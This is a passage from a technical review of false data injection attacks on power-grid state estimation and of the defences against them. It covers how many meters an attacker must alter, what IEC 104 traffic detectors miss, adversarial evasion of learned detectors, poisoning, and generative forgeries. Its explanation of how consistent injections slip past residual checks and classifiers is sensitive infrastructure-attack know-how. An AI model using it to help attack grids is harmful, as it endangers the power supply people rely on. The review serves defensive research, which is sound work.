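A version of the 14-bus experiment that used the real power at each bus also restricted which readings the attacker could alter. As the number of alterable readings fell, the pass rate declined gradually, then dropped sharply below a certain number because the alterable readings could no longer compensate for the fixed ones.

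### Attackers with a partly wrong model

An attacker's model of the grid may also be only partly right. Hoque and colleagues tested the two extremes of attacker knowledge on the 14-bus system with the DC model. Attacks made without any knowledge of the grid's layout raised the residual from 0.0039 to 0.068, and the physical check caught 99% of them. Attacks made with full knowledge left the residual at 0.0039, and the check caught 7% of them, close to the measured false-alarm rate of 6%.

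A further experiment varied the share of an injection that the attacker could make consistent, starting from a change to a single branch. Attackers in the middle of the range were the easiest to catch because they changed many readings by large amounts, and the inconsistent parts left a larger residual than a single false reading did.

For the same intended shift, partial knowledge still makes an attack much harder to detect. Suppose the attacker in the triangle wants to shift x1 by 1.0 and correctly alters the first reading, but misjudges the effect on the third by 20%. The residual is 0.115, which is twice what a change of 0.1 to one meter leaves but far below the 0.58 left by changing the first meter alone by the full 1.0. Partial knowledge is dangerous to the attacker mainly because it encourages the attacker to make larger changes than the model can support.

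Hoque and colleagues also ran injections designed with the DC model through the AC chi-square test. The test stopped flagging them only when the attacker's knowledge of the layout reached somewhere between 50% and 100%. With that much knowledge, the error from the linear approximation was small enough to pass as meter noise. As the sine example suggests, this error grows with the size of the shift and with the angle difference already on the line. The AC model should therefore protect better against large shifts on heavily loaded lines than against small shifts when load is light.

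Xiao and Weng's attacker had no grid model but passed the test more than 90% of the time when it had the full set of recordings. An attacker needs accurate relations between the readings, which can come from a stolen model or enough past data, but either source can go out of date. Xiao and Weng varied load and generation in their simulations, but crews on an operating grid also take lines out of service. Each line outage changes h, so a month-old recording may describe a manifold that the grid's readings no longer lie on.

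### How many meters an attack has to reach

The consistency test still forces an attacker to change several readings together, by amounts that match the physics. Liu, Ning and Reiter measured this burden under the DC model on test systems of up to 300 buses.

They proved that an attacker who can alter more than m − n readings can always find a consistent injection. In the triangle, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. In their 300-bus system, which has 1,122 meters, the guarantee requires control of more than about 73% of the meters. But when they picked only 30% of the meters at random, a consistent injection existed in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus system and about 10% on the 118-bus system. With 40% of the meters on the 300-bus system, one existed in almost every trial.

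An attacker who is free to choose the meters needs far fewer. Altering four was enough for some consistent injection in every system tested, from 9 buses to 300, because each angle affects only the readings on nearby lines and buses. With only those four, the attacker can cause an error in the estimate but cannot choose what it is. To put a chosen error into a chosen angle on the 300-bus system, the attacker typically had to alter about 10 meters, and never more than 27, if other angles could also change. If all the other angles had to stay the same, the maximum was just under 40. Putting errors into ten chosen angles at once took between 55 and 140 meters, at most about an eighth of the total.

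These counts cover only real power. An AC estimator also uses voltage and reactive power readings, so a consistent injection would usually have to alter more readings. The injection would also have to keep changing with the load, because the right alterations depend on the grid's current state and new readings arrive every few seconds.

An attacker who can't reach enough meters can still make small changes that often go undetected, because the test has to tolerate ordinary noise. In the triangle, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, a change of 0.034 to the first reading alone moves the estimate of x1 by 0.023, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses it about half the time. Liu, Ning and Reiter studied this kind of attack when the attacker controlled at most 10% of the meters. The largest total error the attacker could hide was more than ten times as large on the 300-bus system as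 on the 9-bus system, partly because a larger system has more angles to spread the error over. The errors in most individual angles were small, but a few angles were much more exposed than the rest.

Many studies overstate how easily an attacker could gain access. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) criticizes the common assumption that every bus has a sensor and that the attacker can alter all of them. An attacker who can alter only some sensors has to make the false readings agree with the genuine ones that still reach the estimator. If an injection requires changing a protected meter, the attacker has to find another that leaves that reading unchanged or accept a residual that may raise the alarm.

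## What network traffic reveals and what it leaves out

A consistent injection must change several readings at once, and those readings reach the control centre as network messages. If changing the readings disturbs the flow of messages, a detector that monitors the network may raise an alarm even though the residual stays normal.

### What a traffic detector measures

IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC 104) is a protocol for exchanging messages between control centres and substations. Each message contains its type, the address of the item concerned, any reported value and a cause of transmission. The cause of transmission records whether the device sent the message on schedule, because something changed, or in reply to a request.

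*On Process Awareness in Detecting Multi-stage Cyberattacks in Smart Grids* (2024) sorts the features a detector can extract from this traffic into three main groups. General network features include round-trip time, throughput and message frequency. Protocol features include the message type, cause and addresses. The third group holds the reported values, control signals and status notices. The first two groups contain nothing about the values except one measure of how much they vary.

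*Outlier Detection in Smart Grid Communication* (2021) bases its detector on the gaps between messages because automated traffic is regular. Adding packet size or the exact commands did not make this statistical approach more accurate.

Other detectors learn the order of messages. Havlena, Holík and Matoušek (2020) model normal conversations with probabilistic automata, which give the probability of each possible next message in each state of the conversation. Their models detected injected commands, network scans and lost connections. *Accurate Automata-Based Detection of Cyber Threats in Smart Grid Communication* (Havlena, Matoušek and colleagues, 2023) refines the method to deal with malware that imitates a legitimate control process and sends only valid messages. A sequence model can flag a valid message at an unexpected point in the conversation.

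A false value in a genuine message doesn't change the message's header or its place in the sequence. If it also adds no delay, the only feature in the first two groups that can change is the one that measures variation in the values. A detector that uses only the other features in those groups then does no better than chance.

### A test on recorded control traffic

Hoque and colleagues tested this on IEC 104 recordings from real and virtual substations. The recordings come from *ICS Dataset for Smart Grid Anomaly Detection*, by Matoušek, Ryšavý and Grofčík, and contain times, network addresses and selected header fields. Because this traffic is slow, Hoque and colleagues cut it into long windows of 120 seconds, which gave 6,470 normal windows and 637 with attacks. A random forest classified each window after training on other windows from the same data.

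| Attack | Windows | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked reports | 65 | 0.98 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Replay of old messages | 105 | 0.87 | 0.79–0.92 |
| Interception | 207 | 0.35 | 0.29–0.42 |
| Masquerade as a legitimate device | 148 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Changed values | 112 | 0.11 | 0.06–0.18 |

The false-alarm rate was 2.4%, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. Hoque and colleagues say a detector in use would need a much lower rate.

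They call blocking and replay structural attacks because these change the pattern of messages. The other three are semantic attacks, which change what the messages mean. By the counts in the table, the detector caught about 45% of all attack windows, but that figure depends mostly on how many windows of each attack the recordings contained.

Even the detection rate for changed values, 0.11, is more than four times the false-alarm rate. The attacks in these recordings therefore probably left some trace in the traffic, perhaps because they delayed messages or added connections. An attacker who left fewer traces should be even harder to detect.

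The random forest was uncertain about most of the semantic attacks it missed, with fewer than 70% of its trees voting for normal operation in 91–96% of those windows. Hoque and colleagues suggest checking the physical measurements for uncertain windows. When the detector left the least certain windows unclassified, macro-F1 on the rest rose only from 0.75 to 0.79. The physical check would also miss any consistent injection in the windows passed to it.

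### Command patterns and timing

Hoque and colleagues then tried a model of the commands. It treats each combination of message type and cause of transmission as a symbol and learns how often each symbol occurs in normal traffic. For each window, it calculates novelty, which is the share of messages whose symbol never occurs in normal traffic. It also calculates surprise, which is the average of −log p, where p is the frequency of a message's symbol in normal traffic, and measures how varied the symbols are.

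Novelty was about zero for every attack, because none of them used an unfamiliar symbol. Surprise rose only for interception, from 2.89 to 3.66. The typical message under interception was one that makes up about 2.6% of normal traffic, compared with 5.6% for the typical message in ordinary traffic. The other attacks consisted of messages that already counted as normal under the model, much as Wagner and Soto built disguised intrusions from familiar system calls.

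Hoque and colleagues call this a command-transition model, but its formulas count symbols regardless of order. The result therefore does not rule out that an automaton like the one used by Havlena and colleagues would catch more of the interception or masquerade attacks. The automaton would still miss a changed value in a genuine message, because the change does not affect the order.

Timing can expose forged messages whose contents look right. Presekal, Semertzis and colleagues (2026), in *Intrusion Detection System for Digital Substations Using Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied the fast messages that substation devices use to report breaker positions and trigger protection. They argue that detectors based mainly on message contents miss good forgeries because their contents differ so little from those of genuine messages. But forged messages change the timing of the traffic because they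 arrive in addition to the genuine ones.

One detector converts the gaps between messages into a frequency spectrum and compares it with the spectrum of normal traffic using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. This improved accuracy by 26% and F1 by 41% over simple statistics such as the mean and standard deviation of the gaps. The complete detector, which also measures how much message contents differ from normal, had accuracy and F1 above 95% in a laboratory with real substation devices.

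Timing is an unreliable safeguard, however. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) found that the timing of observations can mislead industrial detectors, lowering detection for some kinds of traffic and barely changing it for others. They used general industrial data, not power-grid recordings.

### Traffic, physics and both together

In their 14-bus comparison, Hoque and colleagues tested consistent injections and naive value changes, which an attacker makes without knowledge of the grid. To find out which data expose which attacks, they added a structural attack that changed traffic features but left the readings consistent. They trained detectors on the traffic features, on the residuals from state estimation, and on both, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives detection rates over 20 runs.

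| Data used | Structural attack | Naive value change | Consistent injection | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.059 |
| Residuals | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.062 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.062 |

The combined detector caught every attack that was detectable from either the residuals or the traffic features alone. It did no better than chance against consistent injections, which change neither. Its inputs also excluded the estimated state, the only quantity that a consistent injection shifts.

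These results are weaker evidence about traffic than the recorded IEC 104 data, because the traffic was simulated. The false values did not change the simulated traffic features, so the traffic detector was bound to miss them. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat these results as a consistency check rather than independent confirmation.

### A graph network for substations and routers

*Cyber-Physical Fusion for GNN-Based Attack Detection in Smart Power Grids* (Sweeten, Elshazly and colleagues, 2025) combined the two sources in a more realistic setting by connecting real-time simulations of the 14-bus and 30-bus systems to an emulated communication network. Each bus has its own router in the fully monitored version, while only the generators and the most critical loads have network connections in the partly monitored one.

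Their detector is a graph neural network, a model that learns from nodes and the connections between them. The nodes are substations, whose features are electrical measurements, and routers, whose features describe network traffic. Power lines connect substations, network links connect routers, and further links join each router to its substation. The model gives more weight to lines with higher admittance, which carry current more easily. Each layer updates a node's features using those of nearby nodes, so signs of trouble at a router can affect how the model treats its substation. The final layer gives the probability of an attack.

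Sweeten and colleagues trained the model on labelled examples of normal operation and five attacks: false data injection, ransomware, password guessing, a backdoor and remote control of a device. Combining the sources gave detection rates up to 16% higher than using one source alone, and the graph network beat other models by up to 26%. On the fully monitored 30-bus system, the graph network detected 97.8% of ransomware samples, compared with 85.3% for a support vector machine, a simpler classifier. Partial monitoring reduced detection rates by only 1–2%.

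The false injections in this study were fairly easy to find. On the 14-bus system, a recurrent neural network detected 86.5% of them from physical data alone and 83.0% from traffic alone. Traffic worked far better here than in the IEC 104 test because the attack introduced a malicious device that changed the traffic as well as the readings. Hoque and colleagues examined the published data and found that these injections raised the current's variability to about 11 standard deviations above normal. Sweeten and colleagues leave slow injections, which change readings gradually, to future work.

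Hoque and colleagues also found that combining sources improved their own random forest's results on these data. Macro-F1 was 0.77 with physical data alone, 0.85 with traffic alone and 0.96 with both, although shuffling the data inflated these scores. The two most influential features were the number of packets and their total length. Each attack came from a separate recording, so these features may partly identify the recording session.

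Sweeten and colleagues report two false-alarm rates for their general 30-bus detector, 6.4% and 3.2%, without explaining the difference. They tested it on equal numbers of normal and attack samples, but attacks on a real grid are rare. If one sample in 1,000 were an attack, only about 3% of the alarms from a detector with a 98% detection rate and a 3.2% false-alarm rate would be real attacks.

### When a second source makes imitation harder

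A detector that combines network traffic with meter readings can catch more kinds of attack without making normal data any harder to imitate. As with readings from two nearby meters, the attacker has to match the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of traffic and readings occurs. This is harder than matching each source separately only if the traffic narrows down what the readings can be.

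Suppose a message count and a power reading each follow a Gaussian distribution, with a correlation of ρ between them. If an attacker imitates each separately, the divergence for one pair is

D = ρ²/(1 − ρ²) + ½ ln(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.1, D is 0.005, so by Pinsker's inequality a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 10% of the forged pairs. At a correlation of 0.5, D is 0.19 and the limit rises to 36%.

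How closely traffic is tied to readings depends on how devices report. A device that sends readings on a fixed schedule produces the same traffic whatever the values are. If a device instead reports when a value changes, the number of messages depends on events on the grid, so a sudden false jump without the usual burst of messages would look odd. A steady false offset would be harder to notice this way, because the readings would still rise and fall when the true values did.

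Network traffic is more closely tied to physical events when a breaker operates. A fault changes currents and voltages, and protection devices send messages as the breaker opens. Presekal and colleagues compare the traffic history with power measurements to distinguish real faults from forged messages. To pass this comparison, an attacker who forges a breaker message must also produce measurements that show a plausible fault at the right moment.

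Merging network and physical data carelessly can lose the links between them. *On Grid Resiliency* (Al Homoud, Barpanda and colleagues) combines network packets, intrusion alerts and physical readings into samples with 35 features. Most samples had no physical readings, so the paper fills the gaps with averages. An average doesn't depend on the packet it is paired with, so in those samples the physical data barely constrain the traffic. The paper cites earlier work in which training on both sources improved performance by 15–20%, but that gain could come from each source exposing different attacks, so it doesn't show that the combination is harder for an attacker to imitate.

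Hoque and colleagues could not measure this constraint either. Their IEC 104 recordings include no physical measurements, and their test grids have only simulated traffic. The data from Sweeten and colleagues contain both traffic and physical measurements but lack the grid layout needed to construct consistent injections.

The second source must also be out of the attacker's reach. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) proposes placing detectors at intermediate points in the network to check passing measurements against a physical model. The detectors would run inside protected areas of the hardware, which makes them harder to tamper with. But a detector on one link receives only the readings that cross it, so it may have few overlapping measurements to compare, and it cannot recover the original value of a reading that an attacker changed before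 it reached the link.

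## Evading learned classifiers and training them to resist

Consistent injections change the readings without changing the residual, and they need not disturb the network traffic. A classifier that takes the readings as input can detect such an attack if the false state is unlike the normal states in its training data. An attacker who knows this can look for a false state that the classifier labels as normal. Researchers have tried to train classifiers to resist such attacks.

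### Why crude injections stand out

In the three-bus triangle, suppose x1 stays between 0.9 and 1.1 in normal operation and x2 between 0.5 and 0.7. An injection that moves x1 from 1.0 to 2.0 gives readings of 2.0, 0.6 and 1.4. These are consistent with one another, so the residual is zero, but the first reading is nearly twice as high as any in the records. A classifier trained on those records should flag it. If the injection moved x1 only to 1.05, the readings would give the classifier very little evidence of an attack.

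Ozay, Esnaola and colleagues (2015), in *Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid*, made an early case for using classifiers this way. They argued that an injection shifts the readings away from their original values, whether or not the residual changes. Methods that compare samples by distance can use this shift. For example, k-nearest neighbours gives a new sample the most common label among the training samples closest to it.

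Ozay and colleagues' formula adds the size of the injection to the distance between two sets of genuine readings. This sum is generally only an upper limit on the distance after the injection, because an injection can also move readings towards other normal readings. In an example from their paper, an attacker lowers every value in the readings (3, 3) and (5, 5) by 1, which gives (2, 2) and (4, 4), the same values as two sets of genuine readings. They attribute the failure to the attacker making the same change twice. But an attacker who made a different change each time could also produce values that match normal readings, and no classifier could then tell the altered readings from the normal ones.

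The attacks in their experiments were much cruder. The experiments used the IEEE 9-bus, 57-bus and 118-bus systems, with normal readings generated from the operating point supplied with each system and false changes given the same mean and variance as those readings. The classifiers judged one reading at a time, so they could not use the relations between meters. On the 57-bus system, the sparse logistic regression classifier kept its accuracy and detection rate above 0.9 whatever share of the meters the attacker altered. The residual test raised more false alarms than the classifiers. These results show that changes as large as the readings are easy to find, but they are little evidence about smaller ones.

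Hoque and colleagues found the same advantage on the 14-bus system. They trained a random forest on 1,200 normal sets of readings and 1,200 consistent injections, all generated with the DC model. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.951 over 15 random train-test splits, whereas their detector based on residuals alone had done no better than chance.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. Most of the early research dealt with images. Finding an adversarial example is an optimization problem:

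minimise f(x + δ) over all δ in S

Here x is the original input, δ is the change, and S is the set of changes the attacker can make. For evasion, f is the probability the classifier assigns to "attack".

Small changes to many features can add up to a large change in a detector's score. Suppose the score is the sum of 34 features, each measured in standard deviations, and the attacker can change each one by 0.1. The score drops by 3.4 if every change lowers it, but typically moves by only about 0.6 if the changes go up or down at random. The attacker therefore gains a lot from knowing which way to push each feature.

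An attacker can change any pixel in an image independently of the others, but has less freedom with power-system data. *Penetrating the Power Grid* (Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek, 2025) criticizes earlier studies for letting attackers alter any number of features without checking that the result still makes sense. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) likewise argues that realistic changes must be physically plausible and obey the communication protocol.

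This standard is hard to meet in practice. Mutua and colleagues used public recordings from a small testbed with two generators and four relays, the devices that trip breakers. Their attacker knew which features the detector used but not which model, and developed the attack on substitute models. As the attacker was allowed to make larger changes, the accuracy of XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, fell from 94.6% to 72.0%, and that of a random forest fell from 84.7% to 68.0%. A second kind of attack reduced their accuracies to 70.9% and 64.2%, respectively.

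One altered sample that Mutua and colleagues print shows how such edits can break physical relations. In the original sample, the four relays reported frequencies within 0.004 Hz of one another, just below 60 Hz. After the strongest edit, they reported between 62.4 and 62.7 Hz. Mutua and colleagues infer that the attack could damage the grid, since trouble can start above 60.3 Hz, but the edit changes only the reported frequency, and a simple range check would flag it. After the mildest edit, the values ranged from 60.06 to 60.47 Hz, a spread about 100 times as wide as in the original. Relays on one small connected grid should report almost the same frequency in steady operation, so comparing them would probably expose this edit too.

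### What physics leaves the attacker

A consistent injection must preserve the relations between readings, so the attacker has fewer choices. With the 14-bus measurements described earlier, the injection depends on only 27 unknowns, whereas an attacker without this constraint could change all 72 readings independently.

This protects a classifier less than the numbers suggest. Suppose the classifier calculates a weighted sum of the readings, w·z, and raises an alarm when the sum is too high. In the DC model, a consistent injection Hc changes the sum by

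w·Hc = (Hᵀw)·c

If Hᵀw is zero, no consistent injection affects the classifier's score. An attacker can't use one to lower the score, but the classifier can't detect one either, so it is no more useful than the residual against these injections. If Hᵀw is not zero, the classifier responds to some false states, but not to any c for which (Hᵀw)·c is zero. The 14-bus system has 13 unknown angles in the DC model, so the injections it misses form a 12-dimensional space. A classifier can detect consistent injections only by responding to physically possible changes, which the attacker can also make.

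In the triangle, a classifier might check the sum of the first two readings, which is normally 1.6. Raising x1 by 0.5 brings the sum to 2.1. If the attacker also lowers x2 by 0.5, the sum returns to 1.6, but the third reading jumps from 0.4 to 1.4, and a second rule about that reading would catch the attack. A real classifier combines many such rules, and the attacker has to satisfy enough of them at once to avoid an alarm while keeping the harmful false angle.

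### Free edits and possible states

Hoque and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker. In the first experiment, the attackers edited the detector's inputs directly. The data came from the same public grid-testbed recordings as before, and the detector again sorted half-second windows into normal operation and five types of attack. No feature could change by more than a tenth of its standard deviation. One attacker tried random changes, one worked out its changes on a substitute neural network, and an adaptive one queried the random forest itself. These three could alter only electrical features, while a fourth, also adaptive, could alter traffic features as well.

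In the second experiment, on the 14-bus system, the attacker chose false changes to the phase angles, and software recalculated the readings from them. Every altered set of readings therefore matched a possible state under the DC model. An automated search looked for the false state that the random forest was least likely to classify as an attack. A variant left some branches unmetered.

| Experiment | Attacker | Measure | No defence | Adversarial training |
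|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs edited freely | None | Macro-F1 | 0.96 | – |
| | Random search | Macro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| | Substitute model | Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| | Adaptive | Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| | Adaptive, traffic features included | Macro-F1 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Possible states only, 14-bus | None | Macro-F1 | 0.97 | – |
| | Adaptive search | Macro-F1 | 0.33 | – |
| Possible states, some branches unmetered | Adaptive search | Detection rate | 0.26 | 0.53 |

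The free edits are worst cases, and 0.34 is the least realistic result because it assumes the attacker directly controls the traffic features. Macro-F1 also overstates the evasion. In Hoque and colleagues' optimization problem, the attacker lowers the score of whichever class the detector currently predicts. If the detector then labels a ransomware window as a backdoor, macro-F1 falls, but the operator still gets an alarm.

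The 14-bus results are more worrying because the search left the random forest about as useful as a detector that never raises an alarm. With two classes of equal size, such a detector has an F1 of 0.67 for normal samples and 0 for attacks, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.33. The starting figure of 0.97 is slightly high, since the best of the 15 repeated tests reached only 0.960, but the difference is small compared with the fall.

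A more serious weakness is that the experiment's optimization problem sets a maximum size for the false changes but no minimum, so part of the fall could come from injections too small to do harm. The variant with unmetered branches avoids this problem because the attacker had to keep a meaningful error in a chosen part of the state and could adjust only the rest. The detector caught 26% of these attacks, but it was also weaker before the evasion, with a macro-F1 of 0.89.

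The attacker could therefore still evade the classifier when restricted to possible states. How much the restriction hindered the attacker is unclear, because the free-editing experiment used different data, classes and limits. Both 14-bus experiments also use the DC model, and an operator's AC estimator might detect some of the injections that the classifier missed.

### Why weak attacks make a defence look strong

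In the free-editing experiment, the attacker with a substitute model did no better than the one who guessed. The random forest's macro-F1 was 0.80 against the first and 0.79 against the second. The adaptive attacker, who could make changes of the same size to the same features, lowered it to 0.67. Testing against only the first two attackers could therefore make the random forest seem more robust than it is.

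The substitute attack follows the gradient, the slope of a model's score with respect to each feature, to find which way to change each feature. A random forest has no useful gradient because its output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees and stays flat everywhere else. The attacker therefore used the gradient of a small neural network and hoped that the two models made similar mistakes.

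Hoque and colleagues call this gradient masking. A model resists gradient-based attacks because its gradients are useless to the attacker, but small changes to its inputs can still fool it. Masking can be an accident of the model's design, as it is here, or a side effect of a defence. They cite defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first, as an earlier defence that proved insufficient.

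An easy check for gradient masking is to compare a gradient attack with random search. If the gradient attack does no better, it probably isn't testing the model properly. A defence's score also depends on the attack used to test it. After adversarial training, macro-F1 was 0.90 against the substitute attack but 0.82 against the adaptive one. Even 0.82 may be too high, because a better search might find attacks that the adaptive attacker missed.

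The same doubt applies to the results of Mutua and colleagues, who generated all their attacks with substitute models. They suggest that XGBoost may be more reliable than the other classifiers because it kept the highest accuracy. XGBoost is also made of decision trees, so an attacker who could query it directly might do considerably more damage.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds successful attacks to the training data. It tries to find the model h that solves

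minimise over h: E[ max over δ in S of L(h(x + δ), y) ]

where y is the correct label, L is a penalty for getting it wrong, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part looks for the permitted change that hurts the current model most. The outer part adjusts the model to give the changed sample its original label. Since the adjusted model has new weak points, training has to alternate between the two steps, or at least repeat the search several times.

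The choice of S matters because a model trained on free edits learns to resist many changes that no grid could produce, and may still miss ones that a grid could. Hoque and colleagues therefore trained the 14-bus detector on physically consistent injections, including some that the evasion search had found. This raised the detection rate from 0.26 to 0.53 in the variant with unmetered branches, and they describe it as materially better than training that ignores physics.

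The improvement came with a drop in macro-F1 on data without evasion, from 0.89 to 0.84. Hoque and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates for the two detectors, so part of the improvement may come from raising alarms more readily in general.

Some of this loss in performance is unavoidable. If an altered attack has the same readings as a normal sample, the training data contain the same input with two labels, and the model must get one wrong. The ceiling that total variation sets on the detection rate also applies to hardened detectors. Adversarial training can bring a detector closer to this ceiling, but Hoque and colleagues did not calculate it for these attacks, so it is unknown how close 0.53 is.

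Another limitation is that the model learns from particular attacks. Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues argue in *Spatio-Temporal Graph-Based Generation and Detection of Adversarial False Data Injection Evasion Attacks* that an attacker can produce kinds that were not in the training set. A fair test should therefore run the attacker's search again on the hardened model and include attacks of a kind left out of training.

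### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs an existing classifier on many noisy copies of each input and returns the most common label. It makes each copy by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. An attacker might find a small region of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but the noise will move most of the copies out of that region, and those copies will determine the label.

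This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets the winning label, and suppose p is above one half. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, then the probability of that label is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The Neyman-Pearson lemma explains why. The copies of the original and altered inputs follow two Gaussian distributions whose centres are r/σ standard deviations apart. The lemma identifies the region that has probability p under the first distribution and the lowest possible probability under the second, and the formula gives that lowest value. It stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so no change smaller than this certified radius can alter the vote.

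Hoque and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.10. If 90% of the noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius is 0.128. Their attacker could change each of 22 electrical features by 0.10. If the noise and the changes are both measured in standard deviations of the features, changing all 22 by the full amount moves the input a distance of 0.47, far outside the radius. Certifying against this attacker would require all but one or two noisy copies in a million to get the same label. Confirming that level of agreement with 95% confidence would take more than two million copies. Their random forest needs 0.3 milliseconds per window, so classifying the copies one at a time would take about 11 minutes for each half second of data.

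The guarantee also covers less than it may seem to:

- It applies to one input at a time. It says nothing about macro-F1 or the detection rate, and the macro-F1 of 0.80 that Hoque and colleagues report for smoothing against the adaptive attacker is a measurement.
- It promises that the label will stay the same, whether or not the label is right. If the vote calls an attack normal, the guarantee covers that mistake as well.
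- It limits the size of the change to the features, which may have little to do with the harm. A false phase angle can change many readings by more than the certified radius and still describe an ordinary state of the grid.

The measured result is close to that of adversarial training, which reached 0.82 against the same attacker. Hoque and colleagues say that smoothing raised the false-alarm rate to 9.1%, or about 650 false alarms an hour with half-second windows. It is less certain how much of that rate smoothing caused, because in a separate table for the detector without smoothing, the random forest labelled 91% of normal windows correctly on one test split, a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

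### Detectors trained only on normal data

Because adversarial training depends on known attacks, Takiddin and colleagues prefer a detector trained only on data from normal operation. They use a graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sequence of readings and then reconstructs it. Some of its layers combine the readings of connected buses, and others track changes over time. The detector flags readings as suspicious when the network reconstructs them poorly.

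Researchers tested several detectors, including a graph autoencoder, on simulated data from the 14-bus, 39-bus and 118-bus systems. When attackers had full knowledge, their evasive false injections lowered detection rates by 5–26% more than ordinary false injections did. When attackers didn't know the grid's layout and used an invented one instead, the difference was 3–13%. The graph autoencoder's detection rate against these evasive attacks was 5–53% higher than those of the other detectors.

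The width of that last range suggests some comparison detectors were very weak. Takiddin and colleagues also warn that published detection rates are hard to compare because researchers use different grids, attacks and measures. One earlier graph autoencoder had detection rates of 94–99%, but only against simple injections.

A detector that works by reconstructing the readings is not necessarily robust. The learned detector in Xiao and Weng's experiments worked this way and missed almost all the altered readings. An autoencoder can flag only readings it reconstructs badly, and a network flexible enough to reconstruct all normal states may also accurately reconstruct a false state that lies among them.

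Attackers can also evade neural-network detectors on other industrial equipment. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these detectors on a laboratory system for mixing liquids. Evasive attacks cut detection rates by 17–28% when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, by 29–69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge.

### Poisoned training data

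A poisoning attack takes place before training, unlike the attacks described so far. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the detector misses attacks or floods operators with false alarms. An intruder who can alter readings in transit may also be able to alter the stored records a detector learns from.

*Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (Abdeen, Roy and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector designed to withstand both kinds of attack. It protects solar panels and batteries on a distribution grid, which receive their power settings from a central controller. A small program at each device uses the local load and the device's maximum output to predict the setting the device should receive, and raises an alarm if the setting received differs from the prediction by more than a threshold.

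The prediction comes from linear regression. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so a few very wrong records can shift its predictions a lot. Abdeen and colleagues square errors only up to a limit, λ, beyond which the penalty grows linearly. A record with a very large error then has no more influence than one with an error of λ. If the model predicted a single constant and 30% of otherwise identical records had the same error, ordinary regression would be off by 30% of that error, however large, while the robust version would be off by at most 43% of λ.

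Choosing λ is difficult because a lower limit excludes more of the poisoned data but also more of the useful data. Abdeen and colleagues choose λ and the alarm threshold together, using a second set of records with trusted labels. For each candidate pair, they fit the regression to the large, possibly poisoned set, measure how well the resulting detector separates attacks from normal commands in the trusted set, and adjust the pair to reduce errors.

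The test used a simulated 13-bus feeder with 1,000 possibly poisoned records and 200 trusted ones. The comparison method used ordinary regression with a threshold tuned on the same trusted records. The table gives detection rates averaged over ten runs in which the poisoned records were wrong by 100%.

| Size of the false command | 10% poisoned, ordinary | 10% poisoned, robust | 30% poisoned, ordinary | 30% poisoned, robust |
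|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54.4% | 61.5% | 47.3% | 63.2% |
| 70% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 59.0% | 83.2% |
| 100% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 69.4% | 81.6% |

The robust method made little difference when 10% of the records were poisoned, but a large difference when 30% were. It also produced fewer false alarms. In the hardest case, with 30% of the records poisoned and false commands that put the power setting off by 40%, 91.3% of the robust method's alarms were correct, compared with 44.5% for ordinary regression. But the robust method still missed more than a third of the false commands in that case, even though a 40% error is large.

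None of these attacks was adapted to the defence. Abdeen and colleagues changed the commands by fixed percentages and added a little noise, which suits a method designed to discount large errors. An adaptive attacker could keep the poisoned errors below λ, where the method counts them in full, and the later false commands below the alarm threshold. The method also needs trusted examples of attacks (40 of the 200 labelled records in this test), which Abdeen and colleagues acknowledge are rare and hard to obtain.

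## Forged measurements from generative models and the traces they leave

A generative model learns the distribution of a dataset and produces new samples that resemble it. An attacker who trains one on past meter readings could produce forgeries that look like ordinary operation and give a classifier little to flag. The forgeries would also roughly obey the power-flow equations, because the genuine readings do. The attacker may therefore not need a model of the grid, as Xiao and Weng found with their learned measurement manifold.

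Bad-data detection often caught early forgeries from generative models. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, note that only about 55% of the forgeries from iAttackGen, a generator published in 2021, passed it without further refinement. Most early generators used the DC model on systems of 5 to 30 buses, while recent ones handle the AC model on much larger systems.

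### What existing detectors caught

*GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) compared 20 generators built to supply attack examples for training detectors. It used simulated data and two main detectors, the residual test and an autoencoder trained on normal sequences of readings. On the 14-bus system with the DC model, the residual test caught at most 13% of any generator's forgeries, while the autoencoder caught at least 93%. On a set of AC readings from a 14-bus system, the residual test caught none, and the autoencoder caught between 6.5% and 76%, depending on the generator. The autoencoder's threshold allowed about 5% false alarms, so a 6.5% detection rate is barely better than chance.

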